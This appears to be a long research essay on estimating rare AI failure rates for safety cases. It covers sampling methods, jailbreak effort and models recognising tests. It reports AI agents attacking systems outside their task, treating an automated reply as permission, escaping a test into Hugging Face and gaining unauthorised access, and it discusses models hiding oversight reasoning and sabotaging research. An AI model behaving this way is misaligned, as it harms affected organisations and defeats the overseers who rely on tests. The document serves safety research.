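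The explanation also improves forecasts. One can fit a distribution to the single-attempt success rates and calculate the exponent from it, instead of extending the curve of average success. On artificial data with a known exponent, fitting the distribution reduced the relative error about tenfold. But many requests never succeed in the test. After 10,000 refusals, a tester knows only that p is probably below 3 in 10,000. If p were exactly zero for 5% of requests, the share that resist would level off at 5% instead of continuing to fall, and no finite test could distinguish those requests from ones with p at 10⁻⁹. Assuming in a safety case that the power law continued would be cautious.

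### Estimating small probabilities directly

Both kinds of law require accurate values of p, and estimating these by sampling takes a lot of computation if the behaviour is broader than one fixed sentence. Wu and Hilton set out a general version of the problem in 2024. The task is to estimate, for a given model and an exactly defined source of random inputs, the probability of an output too rare to find by ordinary sampling.

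Wu and Hilton used small transformers with one, two and four layers. They chose eight artificial sources of text, such as random hexadecimal digits, and asked how often the model's most likely next token would be a particular one. They ran 4.3 billion random inputs through each model to measure the true probabilities and selected tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. Each estimation method then had to manage with 65,536 runs. (At 10⁻⁹, even 4.3 billion inputs contain only about four examples, so the "true" value is itself uncertain by about half.)

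One way to estimate how often rare failures occur is importance sampling, which draws inputs from a source where failures are more common and then corrects for the difference. Suppose one input in a million causes a failure, and a tester switches to a source that makes each of the failing inputs 100,000 times more likely. One input in ten now fails. The tester counts each failure as 1/100,000 of a failure, and so recovers the one-in-a-million rate from a few hundred runs instead of several million. Wu and Hilton found suitable sources by calculating which tokens would push the model towards a chosen output.

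The correction works only if the new source produces all the important kinds of failure. If it misses some, the estimate will usually be too low, and the results won't reveal the mistake. If the tester can't find any failing input, the estimate is zero. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function designed so that nobody can work backwards from an output to an input. Importance sampling would be useless there, yet the probability of any given output is easy to estimate because hash outputs behave like random numbers.

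Their other approach, activation extrapolation, doesn't need to find a failure. In its best version, they recorded the model's final internal activations on n inputs and split each set into two uncorrelated parts. Combining every first part with every second part gives n² artificial sets, so 65,536 runs give 4.3 billion. They then counted how many of these would produce the rare token. The method assumes the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts can still be extreme at the same time. Importance sampling was more accurate overall in these tests, and both approaches beat ordinary sampling.

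### Splitting a rare event into steps

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the same models and the same true probabilities to test multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. To reach a one-in-a-billion event, a tester could start with many random cases, keep the 10% closest to failing, make slightly altered copies of those, and repeat. Nine such steps, each with a probability of 1/10, give a combined probability of 10⁻⁹.

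Their version alters the model's activations instead of its input text. A score measures how far the target token is behind the model's top-ranked token, and each step requires a smaller gap. To keep the copies typical of real activations, Parulekar and Liu fitted a heavy-tailed distribution to those activations and altered the copies in ways consistent with it. The final estimate is right only if the fitted distribution is right in its tail, where there are few data to check it. They traced some severe underestimates to a poor fit there.

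Which method is best depends on how one scores the errors. If P is the true probability and Q the estimate, Wu and Hilton's penalty is

P/Q − ln(P/Q) − 1

An estimate ten times too low costs 6.7 and one ten times too high costs 1.4, which suits safety work. But an estimate of zero costs infinity. Wu and Hilton avoided this by adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, and a developer with a real model wouldn't have those. Parulekar and Liu propose a penalty that remains finite at zero:

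∫ (t − P)/(t + ε)^α dt, from t = P to t = Q

Here ε is a very small constant, and α controls how much worse it is to guess too low than too high. At α = 1.5 the two are about equally bad. With α = 2 and ε = 0, the formula becomes Wu and Hilton's. For any α, an estimator does best on average by reporting its actual estimate, so the formula is what statisticians call a proper scoring rule.

With α = 1.5, multilevel splitting was the best method on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with activation extrapolation on the two-layer model. With α = 2, activation extrapolation was the best method because it tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. Overestimates can be acceptable in a safety case, but only if there is some reason to expect the method to overestimate on the next model too.

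### Harmful answers from real language models

Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to full answers from five openly available chat models, changing the model rather than the input. They computed the average difference between a model's activations on harmful and harmless examples, then added a multiple of that difference to the activations as the model wrote. This made harmful answers much more frequent. They weighted each harmful answer by the probability that the original model would write it, divided by the probability that the altered model would. To keep these ratios from becoming too extreme, they could mix the two models or switch back to the original after the first few tokens.

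With 500 answers per query, the researchers could estimate probabilities of about 10⁻⁴, while ordinary sampling needed 10 to 20 times as many answers. They checked the estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples per query, so estimates much below 10⁻⁴ remain untested. The paper lists some that are far smaller, including 5 × 10⁻¹² for Microsoft's Phi-4 when asked for ways to make someone feel inferior. An estimate that low could mean that harmful answers are extremely rare, or that the altered model never produced the kind of harmful answer the original would give.

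Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to trick the target. The rewordings often changed the estimated probability by several orders of magnitude. For the request above, the worst rewording had a probability of 0.15%, which is high enough to confirm by ordinary sampling. So even if we know p precisely for one query, we know little about what will happen when a user asks the same thing in other words.

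They dealt with this by estimating p for each query in a collection. If F(t) is the share of queries with p no higher than t, the probability that the worst of n new queries exceeds t is 1 − F(t)ⁿ. They used 30% of 7,725 reworded queries to predict the worst cases among the remaining 70%, and the predictions were accurate. This test was easier than the one Jones and colleagues used, because the second group was only about 2.3 times as large as the first and both contained rewordings of the same 309 requests.

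The table compares the rarest cases that researchers have checked against a known answer.

| Work | Models | What is rare | Rarest case checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | Claude 3 and 3.5 | The worst query in a large set | About 1 query in 90,000 |
| Wu and Hilton | Transformers with 1 to 4 layers | Random inputs that lead to one chosen token | 10⁻⁹ |
| Angell and colleagues | Five chat models, from Llama-3.2-1B to Phi-4 | Harmful answers to a fixed query | About 10⁻⁴ |
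| Parulekar and Liu | Transformers with 1 to 4 layers | Random inputs that lead to one chosen token | 10⁻⁹ |

Only estimates for tiny models and single tokens reach the low failure rates a safety case needs. For harmful answers from useful models, estimates have only been checked at rates about 100,000 times higher. Better methods can't easily close this gap, since checking an estimate of 10⁻⁹ for full answers requires sampling and judging billions of them.

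The other methods for estimating p need access to a model's internal workings, or at least to the probabilities it assigns, which companies often withhold. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) introduced RARETRAP, a method that needs only the model's answers. It draws a few random numbers from a bell curve and turns them into a prompt using a second language model's list of tokens. It then applies multilevel splitting to those numbers, keeping the ones whose prompts lead to the most extreme answers. Eshra and colleagues measured two kinds of wasteful behaviour, very long answers and endless repetition. They tested ten open models on both, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on long answers, in some cases with as few as 200 queries.

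The probabilities apply to prompts made by this recipe, which need not resemble anything a user would type, and they changed when Eshra and colleagues used a different second model. The researchers present the results as a controlled way to compare models, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use. Splitting also needs a behaviour that a program can measure on a smooth scale. Length and repetition are easy to measure this way, but it is hard to define a scale for how close an answer comes to helping with a weapon.

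### Calculating a probability from the weights

Physicists don't estimate the chance of a lopsided gas by watching gases. They calculate it from the properties of the molecules. The Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did their work, has made a start on the equivalent for networks. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, calculate the average output of a network from its weights alone, without running a single input through it. (MLPs, or multilayer perceptrons, are plain networks of the kind described earlier, and this Wu is a different person.)

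When a single neuron applies ReLU to an input that follows a standard bell curve, its average output can be calculated without sampling. It is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from ten thousand random samples would be accurate only to within about 0.006. In a network, the inputs to later neurons no longer follow exact bell curves and depend on one another. Wu and colleagues therefore track numbers called cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the averages, the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and higher orders measure departures from a bell curve. The method updates the cumulants at each layer, keeping only those up to some maximum order K.

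The squared error shrinks as 1/nᴷ, where n is the width, so the calculation gets more accurate as the network gets wider, just as predictions for a gas improve with more molecules. Wu and colleagues prove that for wide enough networks of a fixed depth, the best version needs about n times less computation than sampling to reach the same accuracy. Their proof assumes that φ is a polynomial, but the experiments, most of which used ReLU, agree with it.

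The infinite-width theories mostly fix the input and average over random weights, so they describe a typical network. Wu and colleagues instead fix the weights and average over random inputs, which is what a safety case needs because it concerns one particular network. Physicists call the first an annealed average and the second a quenched one.

The method does especially well on rare events. In networks of width 256 with four hidden layers, Wu and colleagues estimated how often a value in the last hidden layer would exceed a high threshold. Using as much computation as 5,695 samples would take, the method's typical error was below 30% for probabilities of about 2 × 10⁻⁶. Ordinary sampling would have had a 1% chance of producing even one such event. The method beat every alternative they tried for probabilities down to about 2 × 10⁻⁸.

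But these networks were untrained, and their inputs were random numbers drawn from a bell curve. Training gives the weights a structure that the calculation doesn't allow for. Wu and colleagues suggest treating trained weights as part structure and part randomness, and they expect that finding the structure will require a record of the training run. Real inputs are also a problem, because no formula exists for the distribution of human text. Depth is another. In networks with eight hidden layers of width 256, the most detailed version of the calculation did worse than sampling.

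If researchers overcome these obstacles, developers could train a network to make a rare failure less likely, even if that failure had never occurred. This is possible because the calculation shows how the estimated probability would change if any weight changed. In a first demonstration, Wu and colleagues used this method to train a network with eight neurons per layer to imitate a random network with 16. It worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

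### A formula for individual conversations

The tipping formula of Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo is more ambitious, because it is meant to predict whether a particular conversation will turn bad rather than how often failures occur. According to Homeland Security Newswire, it also distinguishes conversations that turn bad at once from those that do so only after a run of acceptable answers. Johnson and Huo picture good and bad answers as valleys in a landscape, and everything said so far affects which valley the model's next output falls into.

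The formula got 18 of 19 cases right, but the news account doesn't give the formula or explain how the researchers chose the cases. Coin flips would do as well only about four times in 100,000. A fairer comparison is with a rule that always predicts the most common outcome. If nine out of ten such conversations ended the same way, that rule would get at least 18 of 19 right 42% of the time. The news account describes the 19 as cases of tipping. If all of them did tip, they don't show how often the formula would raise a false alarm about a conversation that stays safe.

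Showing that the formula misses fewer than 1% of dangerous turns would take about 300 independent cases with no misses, by the rule of three, or about 470 with one miss. According to the article, tests on large commercial chatbots also showed the patterns the formula suggests, but this is weaker evidence than a count of correct predictions.

Johnson and Huo asked the same models the same questions, about vaccines, hurting people and self-harm, in two orders. Every answer was undesirable in one order and acceptable in the other. This matters whether or not their formula is right, because it means that an elicitation probability depends on the whole conversation, not just its last question. Ten questions can be asked in 3.6 million orders, so a test that asks each question once, in a fresh conversation, samples very little of what a user might do.

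## Do deployed runs resemble the sample that was tested?

A failure rate measured before release is useful only if it still holds once real users supply the inputs. Engineers who sample a gas likewise assume that the sample represents the rest, and they are rarely wrong. A gas presses no harder on a weak weld than on any other part of its container. Its pressure is the same whether or not anyone measures it, the gas in one cylinder doesn't affect the gas in the next, and the same law will hold next year. Language models can differ from a gas in all of these ways.

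### Steering towards a failure

Suppose a model fails only on queries that have all 20 of certain features, such as a particular tone or format, and that half of ordinary queries have each feature, independently of the others. An ordinary query causes a failure with probability 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. A tester would have to send about 730,000 random queries for an even chance of seeing at least one failure.

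Now suppose the user can tell from each answer whether a change has brought the model closer to failing, perhaps because the refusals become less firm. The user can then start with any query, change one feature at a time, keep only the changes that help, and reach a failure in at most 21 queries. Multilevel splitting reaches rare events in much the same way, but it also tracks how unlikely each step was in order to recover the original probability, which an attacker doesn't need.

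If the answers gave no sign of progress, an attacker would have to try whole combinations one after another. A developer can therefore slow attackers by making refusals uninformative, without changing the failure rate on ordinary queries.

That rate applies only to a stated distribution of inputs. If one query in 10,000 comes from someone with a method that works one time in ten, those queries alone add a failure rate of one in 100,000, which is ten times the original rate. The rate could rise again as soon as someone publishes the method, even though the model hasn't changed. Eshra and colleagues explain that programs that search for failures can find where and how a model fails, but don't measure how probable those failures are under an independently chosen distribution. They think a well-aligned model should keep severe behaviour rare under every distribution that their recipe can produce,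 which is a demanding standard because nobody can test them all.

Testers who attack models often report how much effort an attack took instead of a failure rate. The UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes how long experts at the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, took to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules. The time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, although the experts could still bypass every system they tested. Effort is more like an engineer's safety margin than a failure rate is. But it can't be converted into a probability without knowing how many people will make the effort, and once someone has found a jailbreak, others can copy it in seconds.

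The model can also do the searching itself. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test in which AI agents had to take control of a simulated company network where AISI had not planted any way in. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every run they completed, by forming hypotheses, testing them and building their own tools. A mistake in the router's settings let a model disguise its connections as coming from inside the network. Random traffic would hardly ever exploit such a mistake, but an agent with a goal may look for one, even if its user means no harm.

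### Can a model tell a test from real use?

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish tests from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own runs as tests or real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the runs from every group of standard tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions.

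Suppose a model misbehaves in one in 1,000 real conversations, never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and recognises 99% of tests. Testers will then measure a rate of about one in 100,000. Running more tests will make that estimate more precise, but it will still be about 100 times too low.

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, looked for the ability to tell tests from real use inside 15 open models with 270 million to 70 billion weights. For each model, they subtracted the average activations on prompts typical of real use from the average on test-like prompts, and used the difference to score new prompts. AUROC is the chance that a random test prompt scores higher than a random real one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Its distance from 0.5 grew with model size, roughly as a power law. The researchers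 left out the Qwen models, which did not follow the trend, because they had reportedly seen benchmark questions during training.

Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, included them and found no sign that they had memorised the prompts in this test. In the Qwen 2.5 family, AUROC rose from 0.71 at 0.5 billion weights to 0.79 at 3 billion, then fell to 0.69 at 7 billion. In Gemma 2, it fell steadily from 0.76 at 2 billion weights to 0.59 at 27 billion. With 200 prompts of each kind, the sampling error of each score is only about 0.025, so chance is unlikely to explain these falls. The power law may therefore hold only for the models Chaudhary and colleagues chose. A high score also doesn't mean that a model can use the information. The smallest Llama model had the highest score, 0.87, but was right only 51% of the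 time when Manek asked it directly.

Newer commercial models are better at recognizing tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether records of conversations and agent runs came from tests. AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family. A poor choice of questions could lower a model's score by up to 0.08, which is more than the gap between the oldest and newest OpenAI models, so the researchers chose the questions separately for each model.

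Awareness of being tested can also grow while a single model trains. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a 2026 post by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya on OpenAI's alignment blog, revisits a result that Apollo Research and OpenAI published in September 2025. During part of the training of OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although none of the training tasks were alignment tests.

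A model may recognise more than it writes down. In one test that gave the model an incentive to falsify records, it reasoned about oversight in 55% of runs at the end of this training and misbehaved in 95%. The released model reasoned about oversight in 2.7% of runs and misbehaved in 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether later training had given the model better reasons for behaving well or had taught it not to write down its reasoning about oversight.

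Researchers disagree about how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an Anthropic experiment in which suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's stated awareness made misaligned actions more likely in some cases. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which stated awareness had little effect, but it also reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. Li and colleagues point out that a model may also behave badly because it has noticed that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. Testers therefore can't correct for awareness with a standard factor, since they may not know whether their estimate of bad behaviour is too high or too low.

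### How many independent tests are there?

Suppose a tester runs 100 prompts 100 times each and sees no failures in the 10,000 runs. If the runs were independent, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 0.03% on the failure rate. But if each prompt either always causes a failure or never does, the tester has in effect made only 100 tests, and the limit is 3%.

Most cases lie somewhere between these two. If n runs come in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between runs in the same group, an average over them is as precise as an average over this many independent runs:

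n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With a correlation ρ of 0.1, the 10,000 runs give about as much information as 920 independent runs. If some common influence affects all the runs, they form one large group, and the effective sample size n_eff cannot exceed 1/ρ. A million runs with a correlation of 0.01 would then give no more information than 100 independent runs.

Runs of one model share weights, and runs in one test usually also share instructions and software. In a 2026 exercise, AISI tested seven models on two simulated networks in 122 runs, and some agents took unauthorised actions outside those networks. According to OpenAI, AISI's instructions named the networks the agents could attack but did not explain how they could use the open internet, and AISI thinks this may have contributed. Such a gap affects every run with the same instructions, so more runs would not average it out. If runs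 of the same model had a correlation of 0.5, the 122 runs would provide about as much information as 13 independent ones.

Agents that can exchange messages may also influence one another directly. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR reported in August that many of the agents had joined the same attack.

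In a simple epidemic model, each agent that misbehaves leads an average of R others to do the same. If R is below 1, each initial failure leads to an average of 1/(1 − R) failures in total, which is 2 when R is 0.5 and 10 when R is 0.9. If R is above 1, a single failure can spread to a large share of the agents. Testing agents one at a time measures how often misbehaviour starts but gives no information about R, which depends on how the agents communicate.

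### When the model changes

Developers need a new estimate for each model, even if they had a good one for the last. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes simulated tests that AISI reported in September 2026. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker plants malicious code in software that others rely on. GPT-5.5 never completed such an attack on targets outside the scope of its task, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%. AISI had switched off the classifiers meant to block this activity. Astra often asked for permission first, but when an automated reply told it to use its judgement, it sometimes treated that as approval.

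Nobody appears to have published a trend that predicted this difference. A scaling law for loss could not have predicted it, because no known formula connects loss with a tendency to attack systems outside the scope of a task. The earlier results would not have helped much either, because a forecaster could not have told from them whether the rate was rising. The two percentages match 3 and 14 attacks in 48 runs. If AISI did run each model 48 times, the difference between Astra and Sol is unlikely to be chance, but the absence of attacks by GPT-5.5 would be compatible with a true rate of up to 6%.

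OpenAI's own tests had the opposite result. In realistic browsing and office work, Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions. Both results could be right, because the tests used very different situations, but anyone who extrapolated from OpenAI's tests to AISI's would have been wrong about which model behaved worse.

Training may widen this gap. The newsletter Transformer quotes Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face incident. Particular kinds of misbehaviour had fallen from a high rate in GPT-5.6 to about zero in Astra, but Greenblatt was not encouraged, because he thought this suggested OpenAI was "papering over specific problems". If he is right, the failures that developers measure will decline faster than the ones they don't, so a drop in measured failures will be a poor guide to how common the others are.

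AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of its results, since Astra may have behaved differently after noticing signs that it was in a simulation. The Hugging Face break-in shows that such behaviour isn't confined to simulations. Later the same month, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during its own tests. In both cases, though, the models may have mistaken real systems for part of the exercise.

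Forecasts of ability can also fail when the model changes. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into its hardest simulated network, the one with no planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The network had no human defenders, and a mistake in the router's settings made it easier to break into than AISI intended. A safety case that relied on AISI's prediction would still have been wrong within the year.

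### Measuring again after release

Developers can address many of these problems by keeping usage logs, releasing a model in stages, monitoring it live and re-estimating its failure rate from real traffic. That traffic includes people who try to cause failures, and it contains no artificial tests that the model could recognise. There is also enough of it to reveal rare failures. If a service with a billion queries a day sends 1% of them to a new model, a failure that occurs once in a million queries will appear about ten times on the first day. A day without failures would put the rate below about 3 in 10 million, if the monitor misses nothing and the queries are nearly independent.

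Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tried to forecast how often a new model would misbehave before its release, then checked the forecasts against real use. They took real conversations with an earlier model, removed its last answer and had the new model write a replacement. An automated grader looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the new answers and later in real use. They fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real rates, but made those for earlier models after the fact. GPT-5.2 classified about 5% of the simulated conversations as tests, about the same share as for real ones.

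OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that, across three models, forecast rates of misbehaviour had a correlation of 0.91 with the real rates on a logarithmic scale. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. Some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others in every model, so even a forecast of no change from the previous model could correlate well. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues found that their forecasts were no more accurate overall than a forecast of no change. Among the 11 kinds whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation came closer than the no-change forecast in eight. If each were a coin toss, a result at least that good would happen about one time in nine.

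Williams and colleagues' worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. They predicted 1.7 cases of "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search, per 100,000 answers, and later found 35.2. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the real service, and calculate that without those differences the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. If they are right, most of the large errors came from an engineering problem that can be fixed, unlike a change in what users ask.

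The rates also changed during each model's deployment, and for a typical kind of misbehaviour they varied more within one deployment than between models. Updates to the models' standing instructions may explain part of this variation. Developers therefore have to keep measuring, because last month's rate may no longer hold even if the weights are the same.

Simulation is harder for agents because their actions depend on files and websites that change. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the developer wants to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model imitate the responses of the agent's tools, using saved code and records of earlier responses. When a judge was given a real run and a simulated one, it did no better than guessing at telling which was real.

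For very rare failures, the method has the same limits as ordinary sampling. OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

Live traffic can reveal rarer failures, but only after they have happened. If a model fails ten times on its first day and reviewers need another day to confirm those failures, about ten more will occur before anyone can act. That delay may be acceptable for rude answers, but not for a failure that could kill people. The first stage of a release may go to selected customers, who are less likely than the public to attack the model, so seeing no failures among them is weak evidence about what will happen once anyone can use it.

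## When is a good average enough for a safety argument?

When a harm is the sum of many small errors, the average error rate is the right thing to measure, and a developer who knows it can predict the total harm well. The same error rate can be unacceptable when one error is enough to cause a disaster.

Imagine an AI system that gets 0.1% of its decisions wrong, with each error independent of the others. A retailer uses it for a million refunds of £20, and each mistake costs the full £20. A water company uses it once, to decide whether to open a dam gate. A mistake would cost £20 million, and nobody could undo it.

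| | A million refunds of £20 | One action with £20 million at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | £20,000 | £20,000 |
| Typical departure from the average | £630 | £630,000 |
| Chance of losing more than £24,000 | less than 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance of losing the full £20 million | 10^(−3,000,000) | 1 in 1,000 |

The retailer can treat the £20,000 as a running cost, as shops do with theft. The water company will probably lose nothing, but it can't budget for a loss that is either zero or £20 million. If a thousand such companies each used the system once, the chance of at least one disaster would be 63%.

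The retailer is safe only because the errors are independent. If a software fault had a 0.1% chance of making every refund wrong, and all the refunds were otherwise right, the average error rate would be the same, but the retailer would face the same odds as the water company.

### Low stakes and retraining

Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems behave as their developers intend, precisely defines cases like the retailer's in *Low stakes alignment* (2021). He calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions, so only average behaviour over long periods matters. "Long" means much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain the system. The definition also excludes AI systems that could quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from people.

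Let T be the number of decisions and ρ the most that any one of them can cost if all later decisions are good. Let k be the delay before retraining, counted in decisions. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with a system that always behaves as intended, within a constant multiple of

ρk√T

This limit grows more slowly than T, so the average loss per decision shrinks as the system makes more decisions. For the retailer, ρ is £20 and T is a million. If the constant is 1 and k is 10, the limit is £200,000, or 1% of the money at stake. If k is 1,000, the limit is £20 million, or all the money at stake. For the water company, T is 1 and ρ is £20 million, so the limit gives no protection, however quickly developers retrain.

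Christiano's argument is attractive because it doesn't require developers to foresee difficult inputs. When users start sending new kinds of input, the system may behave badly for a while, but developers keep retraining it on the inputs it receives. If each decision has low stakes, the system does little harm while it adjusts.

Mathematicians have proved limits of this form for gradient descent when the loss is convex, meaning roughly that it has a single valley. A neural network's loss isn't convex, so these proofs don't apply. Christiano still expects something similar in practice, partly because any difficulty in finding good weights would also hold back the well-behaved system in the comparison.

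The argument also needs a score that measures harm correctly. Christiano warns that even in a low-stakes world, things could deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces" that people don't understand. If the retailer's reviewers can't recognise a certain kind of wrong refund, retraining won't reduce it, and the measured error rate will stay low while the losses build up.

### A safety case that tolerates some errors

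*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) applies this reasoning to a much more dangerous system, an AI agent that is slightly better than humans at AI research and works inside the company that built it. The agent might sabotage the research, for example by reporting false results. It works in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre.

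Humans can't reliably judge such work unaided, so developers would train the agent through debate. Two AI systems argue about an answer, and training rewards the one that a human, or a model that imitates human judgement, picks as the winner. Exploring every argument and counterargument would take far too long, so the debaters follow a single path through them. Buhl and colleagues compare this to Go, where a single game between strong players is evidence of which moves were best.

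Their safety case makes four claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate equilibrium of the debate game, in which neither debater could do much better by changing its strategy.
2. In any such equilibrium, the system is wrong in only a small share of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate below a limit, ε.
4. A system with an error rate of ε cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

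Debate training is supposed to limit how many errors the agent makes, but it can't determine which errors remain. Buhl and colleagues therefore assume the worst, that the agent uses every remaining error for sabotage. The safety case then works only if a disaster takes more bad actions than the agent can take before the reset.

If the agent takes 10,000 actions in a run and ε is 0.1%, it makes at most ten errors per run on average. If it averages ten and the errors are independent, disaster is almost certain when Z is 1 and has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ when Z is 50. But an agent that chooses when to make errors could make 50 in every fifth run and none in the others. Its average error rate would still be 0.1%, and one run in five would end in disaster. The limit therefore has to hold within each run as well as on average. Buhl and colleagues want frequent retraining and a debate about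 every action, which should make such bursts harder.

Several of the assumptions are unproven, and one major gap is exploration. If a debater never tries certain strong arguments during training, it is never rewarded for them, so training could seem complete when it isn't. Buhl and colleagues don't know how to rule this out, but one of their ideas is to freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, that debater was probably already playing as well as it could.

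A debater might also use an argument with a flaw that neither side could find with a realistic amount of computation. Buhl and colleagues think a new form of debate avoids this problem, but only if small changes in the probabilities that go into the debate don't change its outcome, and they have no evidence yet that this is true. A bias shared by all the judges would also be a problem, because it wouldn't cancel out over the course of training as their random mistakes should.

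Experiments offer limited support. Debate has improved judges' accuracy when the debaters had information that the judges lacked, but not when the debaters had little or no such advantage.

Even if the error rate is low, the agent might write statements that are misleading but technically true. The debates might miss these, and the damage could add up over many papers. Resetting the datacentre gives the agent less chance to coordinate its errors across runs, but copies of one model might act alike without communicating.

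Buhl and colleagues accept that the argument isn't strong with current techniques. It also doesn't cover systems that could do great damage in a few actions, because retraining would come too late. For such a system, they suggest applying debate to many candidate actions before it takes any of them.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, a critique from people who study conventional safety cases, objects that research of this kind rarely treats a safety case as a tool for reducing hazards throughout a system's life. The debate sketch partly meets this objection because it includes correction during use, and because developers would have to study in detail how sabotage could happen before they could estimate Z.

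### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

Fifty random mistakes in a research project are much less likely to cause a disaster than fifty that all serve the same end. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to find out which kind language models make. They gave a model the same question many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is the scatter of its answers around that average. "Error-incoherence" is variance's share of the total error. A model that always chooses the same wrong option scores 0, and one whose errors are all inconsistent scores 1.

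The split between bias and variance determines how much averaging helps. If bias² is 0.02 and variance is 0.08, averaging ten independent answers cuts the mean squared error from 0.10 to 0.028. If the two figures are reversed, the error falls only to 0.082.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family, all current in mid-2025. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repaired software, and responded to questions about risky behaviour, including one about disconnecting the model. The researchers generally collected at least 30 answers to each question.

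In every setting, errors became less consistent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Since models tend to reason for longer on harder questions, Hägele and colleagues also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were less consistent, although their accuracy was similar. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent ones on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy.

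They also trained small transformers to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Next-token loss fell as a clean power law with model size. When the models had to continue from their own predictions, larger ones did better, but bias fell much faster with size than variance did. Variance therefore made up more of the remaining error in larger models, a change that was not visible in the loss curve.

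Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to each science question. Variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, as theory predicts, but bias did not change. Averaging works only when a model can try again, so it can't undo an action such as deleting a file.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI's failures at complex tasks will probably look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. That would help a safety case that depends on errors being uncoordinated.

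Critics think the study offers much less reassurance than this. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the forum writer RobertM points out that error-incoherence measures variance as a share of total error, so a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as extremely incoherent even though it is almost always right. A rock would count as perfectly coherent. RobertM also argues that in most of the experiments, larger models' errors were at least as consistent as smaller models'. The small transformers missed their target because they lacked ability, so their errors are weak evidence about a capable model with the wrong goal.

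RobertM also complains that the study largely assumes that models don't deceive. A model that answered test questions correctly while hiding a harmful aim would show almost no bias.

In a reply, Hägele and colleagues accepted some of these points and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. They now describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as "inconsistent", and call the result for long tasks their most robust finding.

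The questions themselves might also explain that result. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that for many questions, a long chain of reasoning can plausibly justify more of the answer options than a short one can. Answers from long attempts would then vary more, whichever model gave them. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that the measure combines failures with different causes and remedies.

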